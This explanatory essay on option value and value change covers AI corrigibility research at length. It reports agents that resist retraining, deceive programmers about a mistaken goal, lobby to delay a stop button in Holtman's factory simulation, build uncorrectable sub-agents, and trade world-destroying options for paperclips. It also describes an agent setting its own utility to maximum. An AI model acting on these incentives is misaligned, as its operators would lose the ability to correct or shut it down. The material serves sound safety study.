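# Whether keeping options open can replace caring about future values

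## Agents that expect their values to change

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard models hold the agent's values fixed and let only its information vary. But values do change, and sometimes an agent can foresee the change. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives two ordinary examples: people who were indifferent to raising a child become devoted to one, and emigrants drift towards the values of the society they have joined. Engineers can also rewrite the goals of a machine that is already running.

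An agent that expects its values to change has to act now and will judge the results later by different values. It can bind itself so that its present aims prevail whatever it later wants, leave itself room to choose again, or start giving weight to its later values now. Leaving room to choose again looks like the modest choice because it seems to spare the agent from caring about values it does not yet hold. Whether it does is an open question in conservation economics, rational choice theory and research on AI systems that accept correction.

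### A career chosen before a child

Suppose Nora, a marine engineer, is choosing between a career at sea and a job with a practice in her home town. She has no children and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will have one within the year. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by one standard. Nora has one now and would have a different one as a parent. The numbers in this example are invented.

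| Outcome | Nora's standard now | Nora's standard as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| A career at sea that goes well | 10 | 1 |
| A career at sea that goes badly | 2 | 1 |
| The practice in town | 6 | 9 |

She puts the chance that the sea would suit her career at 70 per cent. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so by her present standard the sea is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, more than the 6 she gives to the town. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the usual defence of choosing by such averages in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), arguing that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for each move and end up back where they started.

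Suppose the shipping company offers Nora either a ten-year contract, with a penalty for leaving that she could never afford, or a trial year, after which she may stay or take the job in town. A menu is the set of outcomes from which an agent can still choose later. The trial year leaves two outcomes on Nora's menu, and the contract leaves one. Flexibility is having a later choice among several outcomes. A commitment is a present act that removes later choices, such as signing the ten-year contract.

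An act is irreversible if nobody can later undo its effects without great difficulty. Irreversibility is different from commitment, though the two are easy to confuse, because an irreversible act can still leave the agent with many options. Having a child is about as irreversible as anything people do, yet a parent may still have a dozen careers to choose from.

### Learning something and coming to value something else

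Three different events could lead Nora to give up the sea, and only one of them is a change of values.

She might learn a fact, such as that the company is close to bankruptcy, and lower her estimate of the chance of success from 70 to 20 per cent. The sea then scores 3.6, so she takes the job in town, but the numbers in her column of the table don't change.

She might also find out what she had valued all along. After two months on board, she notices that she had looked forward to working alone on a difficult machine, and the town practice has plenty of those. She corrects her 10, which was a bad estimate of her own standard.

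Alternatively, she has the child. Her knowledge of ships, pay and engines stays the same, but a career at sea that goes well is now worth 1 to her. This is value change in the strict sense, because she now judges outcomes by a different standard.

Real cases can combine learning with a change in values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher L. A. Paul's distinction between experiences that teach a person what something is like and experiences that alter the person's core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably only teaches a person what it tastes like. Parenthood, Paul's standard example, does both. News can also change a person's values without giving them a reason to change. If a friend drowned, Nora might stop liking the sea even though she already knew the exact accident statistics.

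The distinction matters because it can determine whether keeping options open is better or worse than committing. Suppose first that Nora will learn for certain during the trial year whether the sea would go well, and that she will not become a parent. With 70 per cent probability she stays on and gets 10, and otherwise she moves to town and gets 6, for an expected 8.8. The contract was worth 7.6, so flexibility gains her 1.2. Suppose instead that she will learn nothing during the year, but that with 30 per cent probability she becomes a parent and picks the town. By her present standard the trial year is now worth 0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.12, which is 0.48 less than the contract. Her options and her chance of ending up in town are the same in both cases. The results differ because switching after learning something serves her present aims, while her present self can only count a switch caused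 by changed values as a loss.

If both things may happen, independently, the trial year comes to 7.96 and Nora again prefers it to the contract. That choice benefits the parent she may become, though she makes it entirely for other reasons. But if the chance of a child rises to one half, the trial year falls to 7.4, and Nora will sign the contract if she considers only her present aims.

### Why an agent resists a change of aims

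In general, the expected loss is the probability of the change multiplied by the gap in value between what the present self would pick from the menu and what the later self would pick, both measured by the present standard. Here that is 0.3 × (7.6 − 6) = 0.48. The gap can be zero but never negative, because the present self picks whatever is best by its own standard. So, other things equal, an agent that judges everything by its present aims never gains from having them replaced, and will often give something up to prevent it. If Nora were certain to become a parent and the trial year taught her nothing, the contract would be worth up to 1.6 to her as protection against her own later choices.

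Omohundro makes the same point about machines, using the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. The agent would then work against its original aims, so it has reason to guard its utility function beforehand. Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to its own contents, storing the function might take so many resources that the agent does better to delete an unused part, or the agent might adopt a visible taste for retaliation to deter others. Even in the deterrence case, the agent changes its aims because the change serves the aims it already has.

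Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved the argument as a theorem under two conditions. The agent must foresee how a modification would affect its later behaviour, and it must judge the future by its current utility function. An agent that meets both conditions will make only modifications that leave its actions just as good by its original utility function. An agent that doesn't foresee these effects is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. The theorem covers changes the agent could make to itself and assumes the agent knows which of its actions would make them. But Everitt and colleagues also conclude that an agent meeting both conditions will resist if its designers got the original function wrong and want to replace it.

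Understanding that its designers made a mistake does not make an agent more willing to have its values corrected. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises a function U and learns that its programmers had meant it to maximise another function, U\*. Switching to U\* still rates poorly according to U, so learning of the mistake gives the agent a motive to deceive its programmers.

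Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows the incentive in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol-car production, and loses 2 points for each one afterwards. Each electric car earns 1 point throughout. The factory makes ten cars per time step, so the agent can earn 20 points a step before the press and at most 10 after it. It can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for a later press. This gives up 2 points, but each step of delay adds 10, ignoring Holtman's discount on later rewards. When the agent could not lobby, it built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones after the press. When one round of lobbying delayed the press by at least a step and a half, the press never came during the 25-step simulation.

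The reward function of Holtman's agent covers the periods before and after the change in aims from the start, so the agent is not quite a pure case of loyalty to present aims. It resists the change because the earlier regime yields more reward. Including later aims in an agent's reward function is therefore not enough on its own to make the agent accept the change.

### Corrigible agents

The opposite of this behaviour has a name. In October 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that works on AI safety, released the paper by Soares and colleagues, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it as the opening of a new problem area, corrigibility. An AI agent is corrigible if it cooperates when authorised people change its aims or shut it down, despite the default incentive to resist. Those authorised people are its operators. Soares and colleagues ask at least four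 things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its operators' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the operators about the fault.
4. It preserves the operators' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself and builds new subsystems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible as well.

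The same paper separately lists five conditions on the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button, which apply to a narrower toy problem.

Soares and colleagues think the operators could not get all this by making the agent unsure of its own utility function so that it keeps learning from them, because learning is different from value change. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by voicing their displeasure if it does something alarming. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It is open to evidence on that question, but it judges everything it learns by its original standard, and it would still resist being turned off when the programmers wanted it to stop drugging people.

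An agent can meet the first requirement by submitting to correction itself, yet fail the fourth by building systems that cannot be corrected. Soares and colleagues analyse an agent whose utility function compensates it exactly for being shut down, so it will give up nothing to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Suppose this agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but it will not give up even a small amount of utility to do so, because the compensation makes up for whatever harm the runaway machines would do. Requiring the agent to preserve correctability above all else does not solve the problem either, since it might then use enormous resources to check and recheck that it could still shut down.

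Of the four requirements, this one bears most directly on keeping options open. It concerns how the agent's actions today affect choices that someone will want to make later, based on aims the agent does not yet have.

### Three policies and a test

Locking in means acting now so that present aims govern later outcomes, as Nora does by signing the contract and the factory agent does by lobbying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. Someone who sees his later self as a different person has good reason to put the money out of that person's reach.

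Keeping options open means preferring actions that leave more options, or more varied ones. Nora takes the trial year because it leaves her two possible careers instead of one. She doesn't have to work out what either would be worth to a parent. This is the policy's main attraction, especially for a designer who doesn't know what aims the operators will want to install next.

Caring now means giving positive weight, at the time of choice, to how good outcomes are by a standard that the agent may hold later. Pettigrew defends a version of it for people, on the ground that present decisions affect future selves. In Nora's case, let her add to each option's present score some weight *w* times its worth to her as a parent, multiplied by the 30 per cent chance that she becomes one. If the trial year teaches her nothing, the contract scores 7.6 + 0.3*w* and the trial year 7.12 + 2.7*w*. The trial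 year wins once *w* exceeds 0.2. (The sum treats points on the two scales as comparable, which philosophers dispute.)

Caring now is different from judging each future moment by whatever standard is in force then. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that judges in this second way does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the maximum score to everything. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its own utility permanently to 1, and then has no reason to play well.

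Offered the trial year, a flexible Nora, who likes having many options, and a caring Nora, who gives enough weight to the parent she may become, do the same thing. Flexibility would replace concern for future values if flexible agents made the same choices as caring ones, at least where a wrong choice would bring a large expected loss by the standards the agent may come to hold. This test considers only conduct, and it allows trivial disagreements. Suppose Nora were sure to become a parent and the practice in town offered a small bonus for signing at once. Caring Nora would sign. Flexible Nora would hold out for a choice she was never going to use and lose the bonus, which is hardly a reason to reject her policy. A serious failure requires an action that keeps many options open while ruining them, and Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, constructs one in *Corrigibility thoughts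 I*.

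## Armstrong's argument that flexibility is not enough

Corrigibility is appealing partly because it seems to require so little of an agent's values. Nayebi (2026), restating the 2015 requirements, calls it a "universally neutral" target for safety, in contrast to trying to specify everything that people value. Armstrong's January 2017 post *Corrigibility thoughts I* is about the fourth requirement, that an agent preserve its operators' ability to correct it even as it builds new agents. Armstrong concludes that this requirement is not neutral, because an agent that meets it must already care about goals that nobody has given it yet.

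### From sub-agents to options

Armstrong's example is an AI that maximises paperclips until its operators turn it into a staple maximiser. It has an income and can buy shares in two companies, General Paperclips and Staples United. Armstrong assumes that the best way to promote either product is to take over the company that makes it.

If the AI trades for itself, it can buy General Paperclips shares that it can never trade again, or shares that it can later exchange for shares in Staples United. It could also give its money to a sub-agent, a second system that it builds to act for it. The sub-agent might maximise only paperclips, or it might be one that the operators can later convert to maximising staples. Locked shares lead to the same results as a paperclip-only sub-agent, and tradeable shares lead to the same results as a convertible one. According to Armstrong, most toy models allow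 this substitution in either direction. A rule about which sub-agents the AI may build is then also a rule about which later choices it must keep open, so the fourth requirement becomes a general demand for flexibility.

Armstrong next gives the AI an option C, which brings in slightly more General Paperclips shares but destroys Staples United and most of the rest of the world. A defender of flexibility can answer that C closes off later choices, so an AI with a general preference for flexibility would avoid it without caring about staples. Armstrong responds to this defence with option D.

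| Option | What it stands for | Paperclip value | Staple value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy General Paperclips shares and never trade again | 100 | 0 |
| B | Buy the same shares but stay free to switch to Staples United | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C | Gain a few more paperclip shares and destroy most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | Cause destruction on C's scale but keep a later choice | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

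Each "or" marks a choice the AI can still make later. Armstrong gives only numbers for D, without a story. An AI that has taken D can keep its 101 paperclip points or give them up to recover 1,000 of the million staple points lost.

Armstrong also assumes that the operators are all but certain to make the change, but the example works even if the change is much less likely. If we judge each option by whichever goal the AI has in the end, and treat the two scales as comparable, B is worth 100 whatever the operators do. If the chance of a change is only one in a thousand, D is worth 0.999 × 101 − 0.001 × 999,000, or about −898. D overtakes B only when that chance falls below roughly one in a million.

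The operators care about this average, but the AI doesn't before the change, because its utility function doesn't include staples. The compensated agent on the building site ignores losses after a shutdown in the same way. Soares and colleagues proved that, for that agent, no such loss, however large, outweighs even the smallest gain during normal running. If staples take the place of shutdown, choosing C over B means a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000,100.

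### A bonus for every open outcome

Armstrong presents the table and draws the conclusion directly from it. The calculation below, including its scoring rule, is a reconstruction and not Armstrong's own. The AI scores each option by the highest paperclip value still reachable under that option, plus a bonus λ for every outcome that remains open. A and C leave one outcome open, while B and D leave two.

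| Option | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 + λ | 100 | 100.5 | 102 | 150 |
| B | 100 + 2λ | 100 | 101 | 104 | 200 |
| C | 101 + λ | 101 | 101.5 | 103 | 151 |
| D | 101 + 2λ | 101 | 102 | 105 | 201 |

A bonus above 1 ranks B above C, as the defender of flexibility wanted, but D earns the same bonus as B and stays 1 point ahead of it at every value of λ. Without a bonus, the AI is indifferent between C and D. With any positive bonus, it strictly prefers D, so rewarding flexibility only determines which of the two disasters it picks.

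A more elaborate bonus does not help if it depends only on how many outcomes are open, because B and D each have two. Rewarding the spread of outcomes would make things worse by favoring D. Armstrong calls D the most flexible option because it allows the widest range of value. By the staple standard, its two outcomes are 1,000 points apart, while B's are 100 points apart.

Crediting the AI with these paperclips may seem unfair, because a staple maximiser would use the later choice differently and the AI will almost certainly never get them. We can instead count expected paperclips, where *q* is the chance that the operators make the change. B's 100 then shrinks to 100(1 − *q*) and D's 101 to 101(1 − *q*), while A and C keep their full value. D now beats C only if the bonus exceeds 101*q*, and below that level the AI takes C. Above it, D still leads B by 1 − *q*. This margin is tiny when *q*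 is close to 1, but an agent that maximises its score will still choose D over B. B never wins, though even a very small weight on staples would put it ahead of D.

### Whether a sub-agent is only a set of choices

Armstrong moved from sub-agents to options partly because he doubted that anyone can say what a sub-agent is. In an earlier post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, he asks whether the word covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer. If no definition works, a designer can't write a rule that applies to sub-agents and nothing else.

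Later mathematical work supports the substitution more firmly. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) develop a calculus for the sets of actions from which an agent can freely choose. The agent's situation can be pictured as a matrix, with a row for each action, a column for each state of its environment, and the resulting world in each cell. In this framework, *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* treats a precommitment as the deletion of rows, so an AI that locks its shares deletes the rows in which it sells them. The weaker agent that remains counts as a sub-agent of the original, so Armstrong's substitution is built into the definition.

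The match is incomplete, however. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* distinguishes an agent that has made a commitment, and so has fewer options, from an agent that belongs to a team. A football player has less refined options than the whole team because the player decides only part of what the team does. A theorem in the same post breaks every sub-agent relation down into a commitment followed by membership of a team. Armstrong's manager takes over all the AI's money, which fits the pattern of a commitment. But an AI could also keep all its shares tradeable and build a second trader that nobody can convert from paperclips. The AI would have as many actions as before, yet the operators could correct only one of the two traders. The fourth requirement therefore covers more than the AI's own flexibility. This gap in Armstrong's equivalence does not support the view that flexibility is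 enough.

For Armstrong's substitution to work, the options must also include conditional plans. Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, imagines an AI called Clippy that wants a paperclip hidden behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door seals all the others. Clippy will be asleep when someone announces the right door, so it programs a robot to go in its place. A robot that picks a door at random finds the paperclip 1 per cent of the time, and a robot that listens to the announcement always finds it. Armstrong hoped to identify sub-agents by how much information they process, but concludes that this will probably fail without some further idea. In this example, a list of a hundred doors cannot replace the listening robot, but the substitution works if the options include opening whichever door the announcement names.

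Armstrong's argument has practical consequences for designers. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for building goals that accept updates. To extend it to new agents, Hudson defines a set of actions that create agents whose goals do not accept updates. This set includes building the paperclip-only manager but not buying shares that can never be sold, because the purchase creates no agent. Yet the purchase leaves a future staple maximiser exactly as badly off as building the manager would.

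### How realistic option D is

Destroying most of the world for one extra point of paperclips is an exaggerated trade, and Armstrong doesn't estimate how often anything like it would be available. But the argument only requires an option that does a little better by the present goal, leaves at least as many outcomes open, and does much worse by the later goal. The AI's score doesn't include staple values, so D would beat B even if its staple values were only slightly lower than B's. The size of the difference affects how much harm the choice does, but not which option the AI chooses. For example, an AI that saved money by dumping solvent in a river could keep all its investments tradeable and still have little to work with if its operators later asked it to restore the fishery.

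It is less certain that such options leave as many outcomes open. Destruction usually removes choices, but Armstrong stipulates that B and D each leave two outcomes open. If B left ten open and D only two, any bonus above one eighth of a point would make the AI choose B. The flexibility policy therefore has a real chance of working here if harmful actions also remove options often enough. But an action can harm people without reducing the AI's score for flexibility, because the score counts only the AI's own options. For example, an AI that owned the only working factories left on Earth might have more options than it had as a minority shareholder in a paperclip company.

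A designer may also never think of the dangerous option. Soares and colleagues expect capable systems to find strategies their programmers never considered, and they cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator. One of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The experiment shows that a search process can settle on an option that meets the stated goal and that no engineer would have thought to exclude. It isn't evidence that ruinous options are common, since the radio did no harm.

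### The condition on Armstrong's conclusion

In the summary of *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong writes that "the AI must care about every possible utility at least a bit", except where "giving the AI extra options can reduce expected utility". An extra option can't reduce expected utility for an agent that understands its options and chooses for itself by a fixed standard, because the agent can ignore it. But an extra option can make things worse for the operators, because the AI chooses according to how many paperclips it expects to get, while they will judge the result by the number of staples.

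Flexibility can still be enough in many cases. If A and B are the only options, any positive bonus makes the AI choose B. Adding C does no harm if the bonus is above 1. The AI switches only when someone adds D, and the operators' result after they make the change then drops from 100 to −999,000. A designer who can keep options like D away from the AI, or who is willing to accept an occasional loss, does not need to make the AI care about staples.

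In 2016, Armstrong listed ways of controlling sub-agents, including reducing the AI's outputs to a specific set. A designer could use the same method to exclude D. But somebody would then have to check each permitted output against the goals that the operators might later adopt, so the concern for later values moves from the AI to the person who draws up the list. That may be satisfactory for a system with forty possible outputs but hopeless for one that can write its own software. In a comment on the same post, Alex Mennen suspected that stopping a superintelligence from creating sub-agents would be much harder than removing its incentive to create them, and Armstrong agreed.

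The example does not prove Armstrong's claim about "every possible utility". The table contains only one later goal and an option that happens to ruin it, and the argument would need a similar option for every possible goal. An AI could also reject D without caring about staples. D destroys most of the world, so an AI that minded the deaths, or that avoided large effects of any kind, would reject it. Limits on an AI's overall impact have their own weaknesses. Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can evade some of them by restricting its own future actions, and that building a sub-agent is just a very clear case of this. The table therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that counting open outcomes cannot rule out D, and that whatever does rule it out must respond to what D destroys.

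### Replies and later posts

Readers of *Corrigibility thoughts I* mostly accepted the arithmetic and argued about what caring meant. One said that caring about staples a bit could also mean having a small probability of caring about them a lot. Another asked why anyone who could control an AI's values would make it indifferent to people's wishes and plan to fix that afterwards. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about what its operators want, and that corrigibility is for agents that don't. One commenter added that even a perfectly corrigible agent might kill its operators before they could correct it, without intending to resist correction, because their deaths served some other goal. This is option C without the shares, and it makes corrigibility a poor fallback for an AI whose other goals are dangerous enough.

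An agent can also keep an option available after it has stopped serving its purpose. In *Corrigibility thoughts II*, Armstrong (2017) considers an AI whose designers have defined correction as a physical event, such as the press of a button. Because the definition doesn't specify who presses the button, the AI is indifferent to replacing its operator with a robot that would press it on the same occasions. If the AI wants to preserve the means of correction and knows that people die, it might even have a reason to prefer the robot. The button would still work, and a count of open outcomes would not fall. When a reader proposed defining the operator as whoever created the AI, Armstrong answered only that a physical event seems much easier to define than an operator or a sub-agent.

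*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) extends the argument to agents that influence what people want. In one example, a valet brings photograph albums to an ageing billionaire who is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The valet can influence how he divides it just by choosing which pictures go on top. In another, the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes one good. Almost anything the valet teaches him will fit those ideas, and will also shape the values by which he later judges the result. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, and that it adds little once we know what they value. Moderate versions could still be useful in the meantime.

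The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah replied that this puts too much weight on outcomes. Christiano would ask what the AI is trying to achieve, and expects an AI that follows such reasoning to be cautious about irreversible commitments. Shah thinks of corrigibility as wanting to help humans and understanding enough to do it well. An AI of this kind would presumably refuse D, but it would do so because it already gives weight to what its users want or will want. The reply therefore has the AI care about people instead of staples, but still requires it to care. Wei Dai added that users may have little idea of how they would like their values to develop, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely determine how those values develop. Christiano agreed that corrigibility does not solve this problem, but considered the problem a lower priority.

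Hudson keeps the two tasks separate. The method lets an agent reject updates without penalty, calculates what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent did reject them, and rewards the agent accordingly. It then adds a small bonus for accepting updates. The agent therefore acts as it would under the original goal but lets its operators change that goal. Given Armstrong's table and a paperclip goal, such an agent would take C or D and then accept its conversion to staples without resistance. Hudson relies on the original goal to ensure that shutting the agent down does no harm. A designer who wanted to rule out C and D would likewise have to build concern for what they destroy into the original goal.

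## What option value and quasi-option value measure

A designer could set the bonus λ in the calculation on Armstrong's example to any number. Economists work out what an open choice is worth by asking what the agent might learn before it has to choose again, and how much that would improve its choice.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to the development of wild land, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average and treated that average as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits he did this too. The shortcut is harmless if the planner can reverse the decision for free, but it leads to errors if the decision is irreversible and the planner will know more later.

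### A forest and a piece of news

The Arrow–Fisher–Henry model has two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a tract of land or leaves it wild. If she develops it, it stays developed, but if she leaves it wild, she can choose again in the second period. She knows what development would bring but not what the wild land will be worth later. She learns that between the two periods, whichever option she chose in the first.

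Suppose developing a forest now yields 10 in the first period and 20 in the second. Leaving it alone yields nothing in the first period. In the second period, the preserved forest will be worth either 50 or 0, with equal odds, and the planner can instead develop it then to get 20. The figures are invented and undiscounted.

| Plan | First period | Second period, forest valuable | Second period, forest worthless | Expected total |
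|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait, then keep the forest regardless | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait, then develop regardless | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then act on the news | 0 | 50 | 20 | 35 |

A planner who ignores the news can choose only among the first three plans. Waiting would give her at most 25, so she develops now for 30. A planner who expects to use the news can also choose the fourth plan, which is worth 35, so she leaves the forest standing.

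Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting. Let F be the forest's worth in the second period, L the worth of developing it then, and E an average weighted by probabilities. Given that the planner preserves the forest now,

quasi-option value = E[max(F, L)] − max(E[F], L).

The first term, the expected maximum with learning, is 35 here. The second, the maximum of the expectations without learning, is 25. The forest therefore has a quasi-option value of 10, enough to reverse the decision. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what she learns.

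Quasi-option value can easily be zero. Suppose the forest will be worth either 28 or 22. The average is still 25 and the planner will still learn the truth, but the forest is worth more than late development in both cases. The news can't change what she does, so she gains nothing by waiting for it and develops now. If instead the forest has a one in four chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless, the average is still 25, but waiting is worth 40 and quasi-option value rises to 15.

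The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the information is. Suppose the planner deciding about the forest worth 50 or 0 can get only a biological survey that is right 80 per cent of the time. She values the forest at 40 after a good report and keeps it, but values it at 10 after a bad one and develops it for 20. Waiting is then worth 30, the same as developing at once. A survey that is right only 60 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the forest is still worth 20 on average after a bad report, so she has no reason to prefer development.

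### A correction to the sums

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the measure as a notional tax on development. A planner who uses averages can still reach the right decision if she subtracts this tax from the value of developing now. In the forest example, she would compare 30 − 10 = 20 with 25 and decide to wait.

Developing now can still be the right choice despite the tax, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible acts are always wrong. If developing now yielded 18 at once instead of 10, it would be worth 38 in all. Waiting would be worth 35, so a planner who waited would lose 3, even though quasi-option value would still be 10. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net gain from preservation, which in this case is −3.

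A planner who has already valued waiting at 35 would be double counting if they added another 10 for quasi-option value, because the 35 includes it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, warns that analysts often make this mistake by listing quasi-option value as a separate part of an environment's total value, alongside the benefits people get from using the environment.

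In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) calculate quasi-option value for a partly realistic case. Breeders hoped to use a perennial wild relative of corn, found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, to make a cheaper crop, but clearing the land would have destroyed the plant. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, against 90 per cent for developing it. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Even so, quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore preserve the land unless development brings at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the first period. A planner who ignored the research under way would clear the land for any first-period gain.

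### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the same problem from the side of business investment. A firm that may build a factory now or later is in much the same position as the holder of a call option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the right. Their option value, in the general form that Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives it, is

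Dixit–Pindyck option value = max(develop now, wait and learn) − max(develop now, never develop).

In the forest example, the Dixit–Pindyck option value is max(30, 35) − max(30, 25) = 5, compared with a quasi-option value of 10.

The two figures differ because they use different baselines. Quasi-option value assumes that the planner waits and measures how much the news then adds. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much she gains from being able to wait, compared with the best she could do if she had to choose now or never. In a now-or-never choice she would take the 30, so her gain is only 5. If developing now were worth 38, she would develop now even if she could wait, so the Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero, while quasi-option value would still be 10.

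Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) had similarly separated quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, because it assumes that the planner hasn't yet developed the land. The unconditional value compares her best plan with the news to her best plan without it, and either plan may be to develop the land. In the forest example, the unconditional value is 35 − 30 = 5. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper proves that the unconditional value can never exceed quasi-option value.

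Fisher nevertheless argued in 1997 that the environmental and financial measures were equivalent. He subtracted the value of the best plan without learning from the value of the best plan with it, and cancelled the value of developing now because it appeared in both. With the forest's numbers, he would remove both 30s from max(30, 35) − max(30, 25) and get 35 − 25 = 10. But the second 30 is the larger number in its bracket, so it has to stay, and the correct difference is 35 − 30 = 5. Mensink and Requate corrected the claim in 2005, and Traeger later worked out the general relation between the two measures.

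Traeger's account also uses net present value and simple option value. Net present value is the gain from developing now instead of never, which for the forest is 30 − 25 = 5. Simple option value is what the chance to develop later adds when no news will come. For the forest it is zero, because without news the planner would not develop later. Developing now is right only if net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Here 5 is less than 10 + 0, so the planner should wait. When waiting is better and net present value is positive, the Dixit–Pindyck value is that sum minus net present value, which here is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5.

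*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recalculates Dixit and Pindyck's example of a widget factory, in which simple option value is large. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with equal odds. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth 600. Committing now to build next year is worth 545, which is the simple option value. Waiting to see the price and building only if it rises is worth 773. Quasi-option value is therefore 773 − 545, or about 227, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173. A manager who compared only the quasi-option value with the 600 from building now would mistakenly build at once. Adding the simple option value brings the value of waiting to 773, so waiting is better.

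The 2015 paper also interprets quasi-option value in terms of financial options. It is the value of being able to abandon the plan that the planner would follow in the second period without news. In the forest example, that plan is to keep the forest. Half the time, the news lets her escape a worthless forest and gain 20, so the option is worth 10 on average. The paper concludes that quasi-option value is of only limited use in applied work. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is a more direct guide to a decision, but finds that quasi-option value and simple option value together better explain why waiting is worthwhile.

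### Weisbrod's option value

Environmental economists had already used the term "option value" in a different sense. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) traces that sense to Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 described an extra value that people attach to keeping a good available when they are unsure whether they will want it. Later research attributed this value to risk aversion, whereas quasi-option value arises even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes. Unlike quasi-option value, Weisbrod's option value also doesn't depend on anyone learning anything before a second decision.

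Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, explains the older measure, Weisbrod's option value, with a proposal that would irreversibly destroy the unique features of Yellowstone National Park. The option price is the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, to keep the possibility of going there. Weisbrod's option value is the option price minus the average benefit the person expects from the park.

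This difference can be positive or negative. Suppose a visitor has 100 to spend, and her utility is the square root of her money. There is an even chance that she will want to see the park, which would then be worth 100 to her, so the expected benefit is 50. If seeing the park would be like winning 100, paying for it now resembles buying a lottery ticket. She will pay at most 43.75, so her option value is −6.25. If missing the park would be like losing 100, paying now resembles buying insurance. She will pay up to 75, so her option value is 25. Mäler shows that the sign depends on how the benefit varies with a person's income and with how much an extra unit of money matters to them. If her uncertainty about what she will want is unrelated to her income, Mäler expects risk aversion to make option value positive, and he considers this the case closest to Weisbrod's.

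In Mäler's model, the visitor's preferences may change. She has a different utility function in each possible future, and she evaluates the park by averaging over all of them. But this averaging already gives weight to each set of preferences she may come to have. If she counted only her present tastes, she would need a different calculation.

### When the prospect of learning favours waiting

In the forest example, the prospect of news made waiting more attractive and left the value of developing now unchanged. The same reasoning applies to any choice between developing a whole tract and leaving it alone, as long as the news arrives whichever the planner chooses. News can't change what the planner does with a tract that is already developed, so the prospect of it doesn't affect the value of developing now. If the tract is still wild, the planner can act on the news, so the value of waiting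 rises or stays the same. The prospect of learning may therefore lead a planner to wait instead of developing, but never the reverse. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

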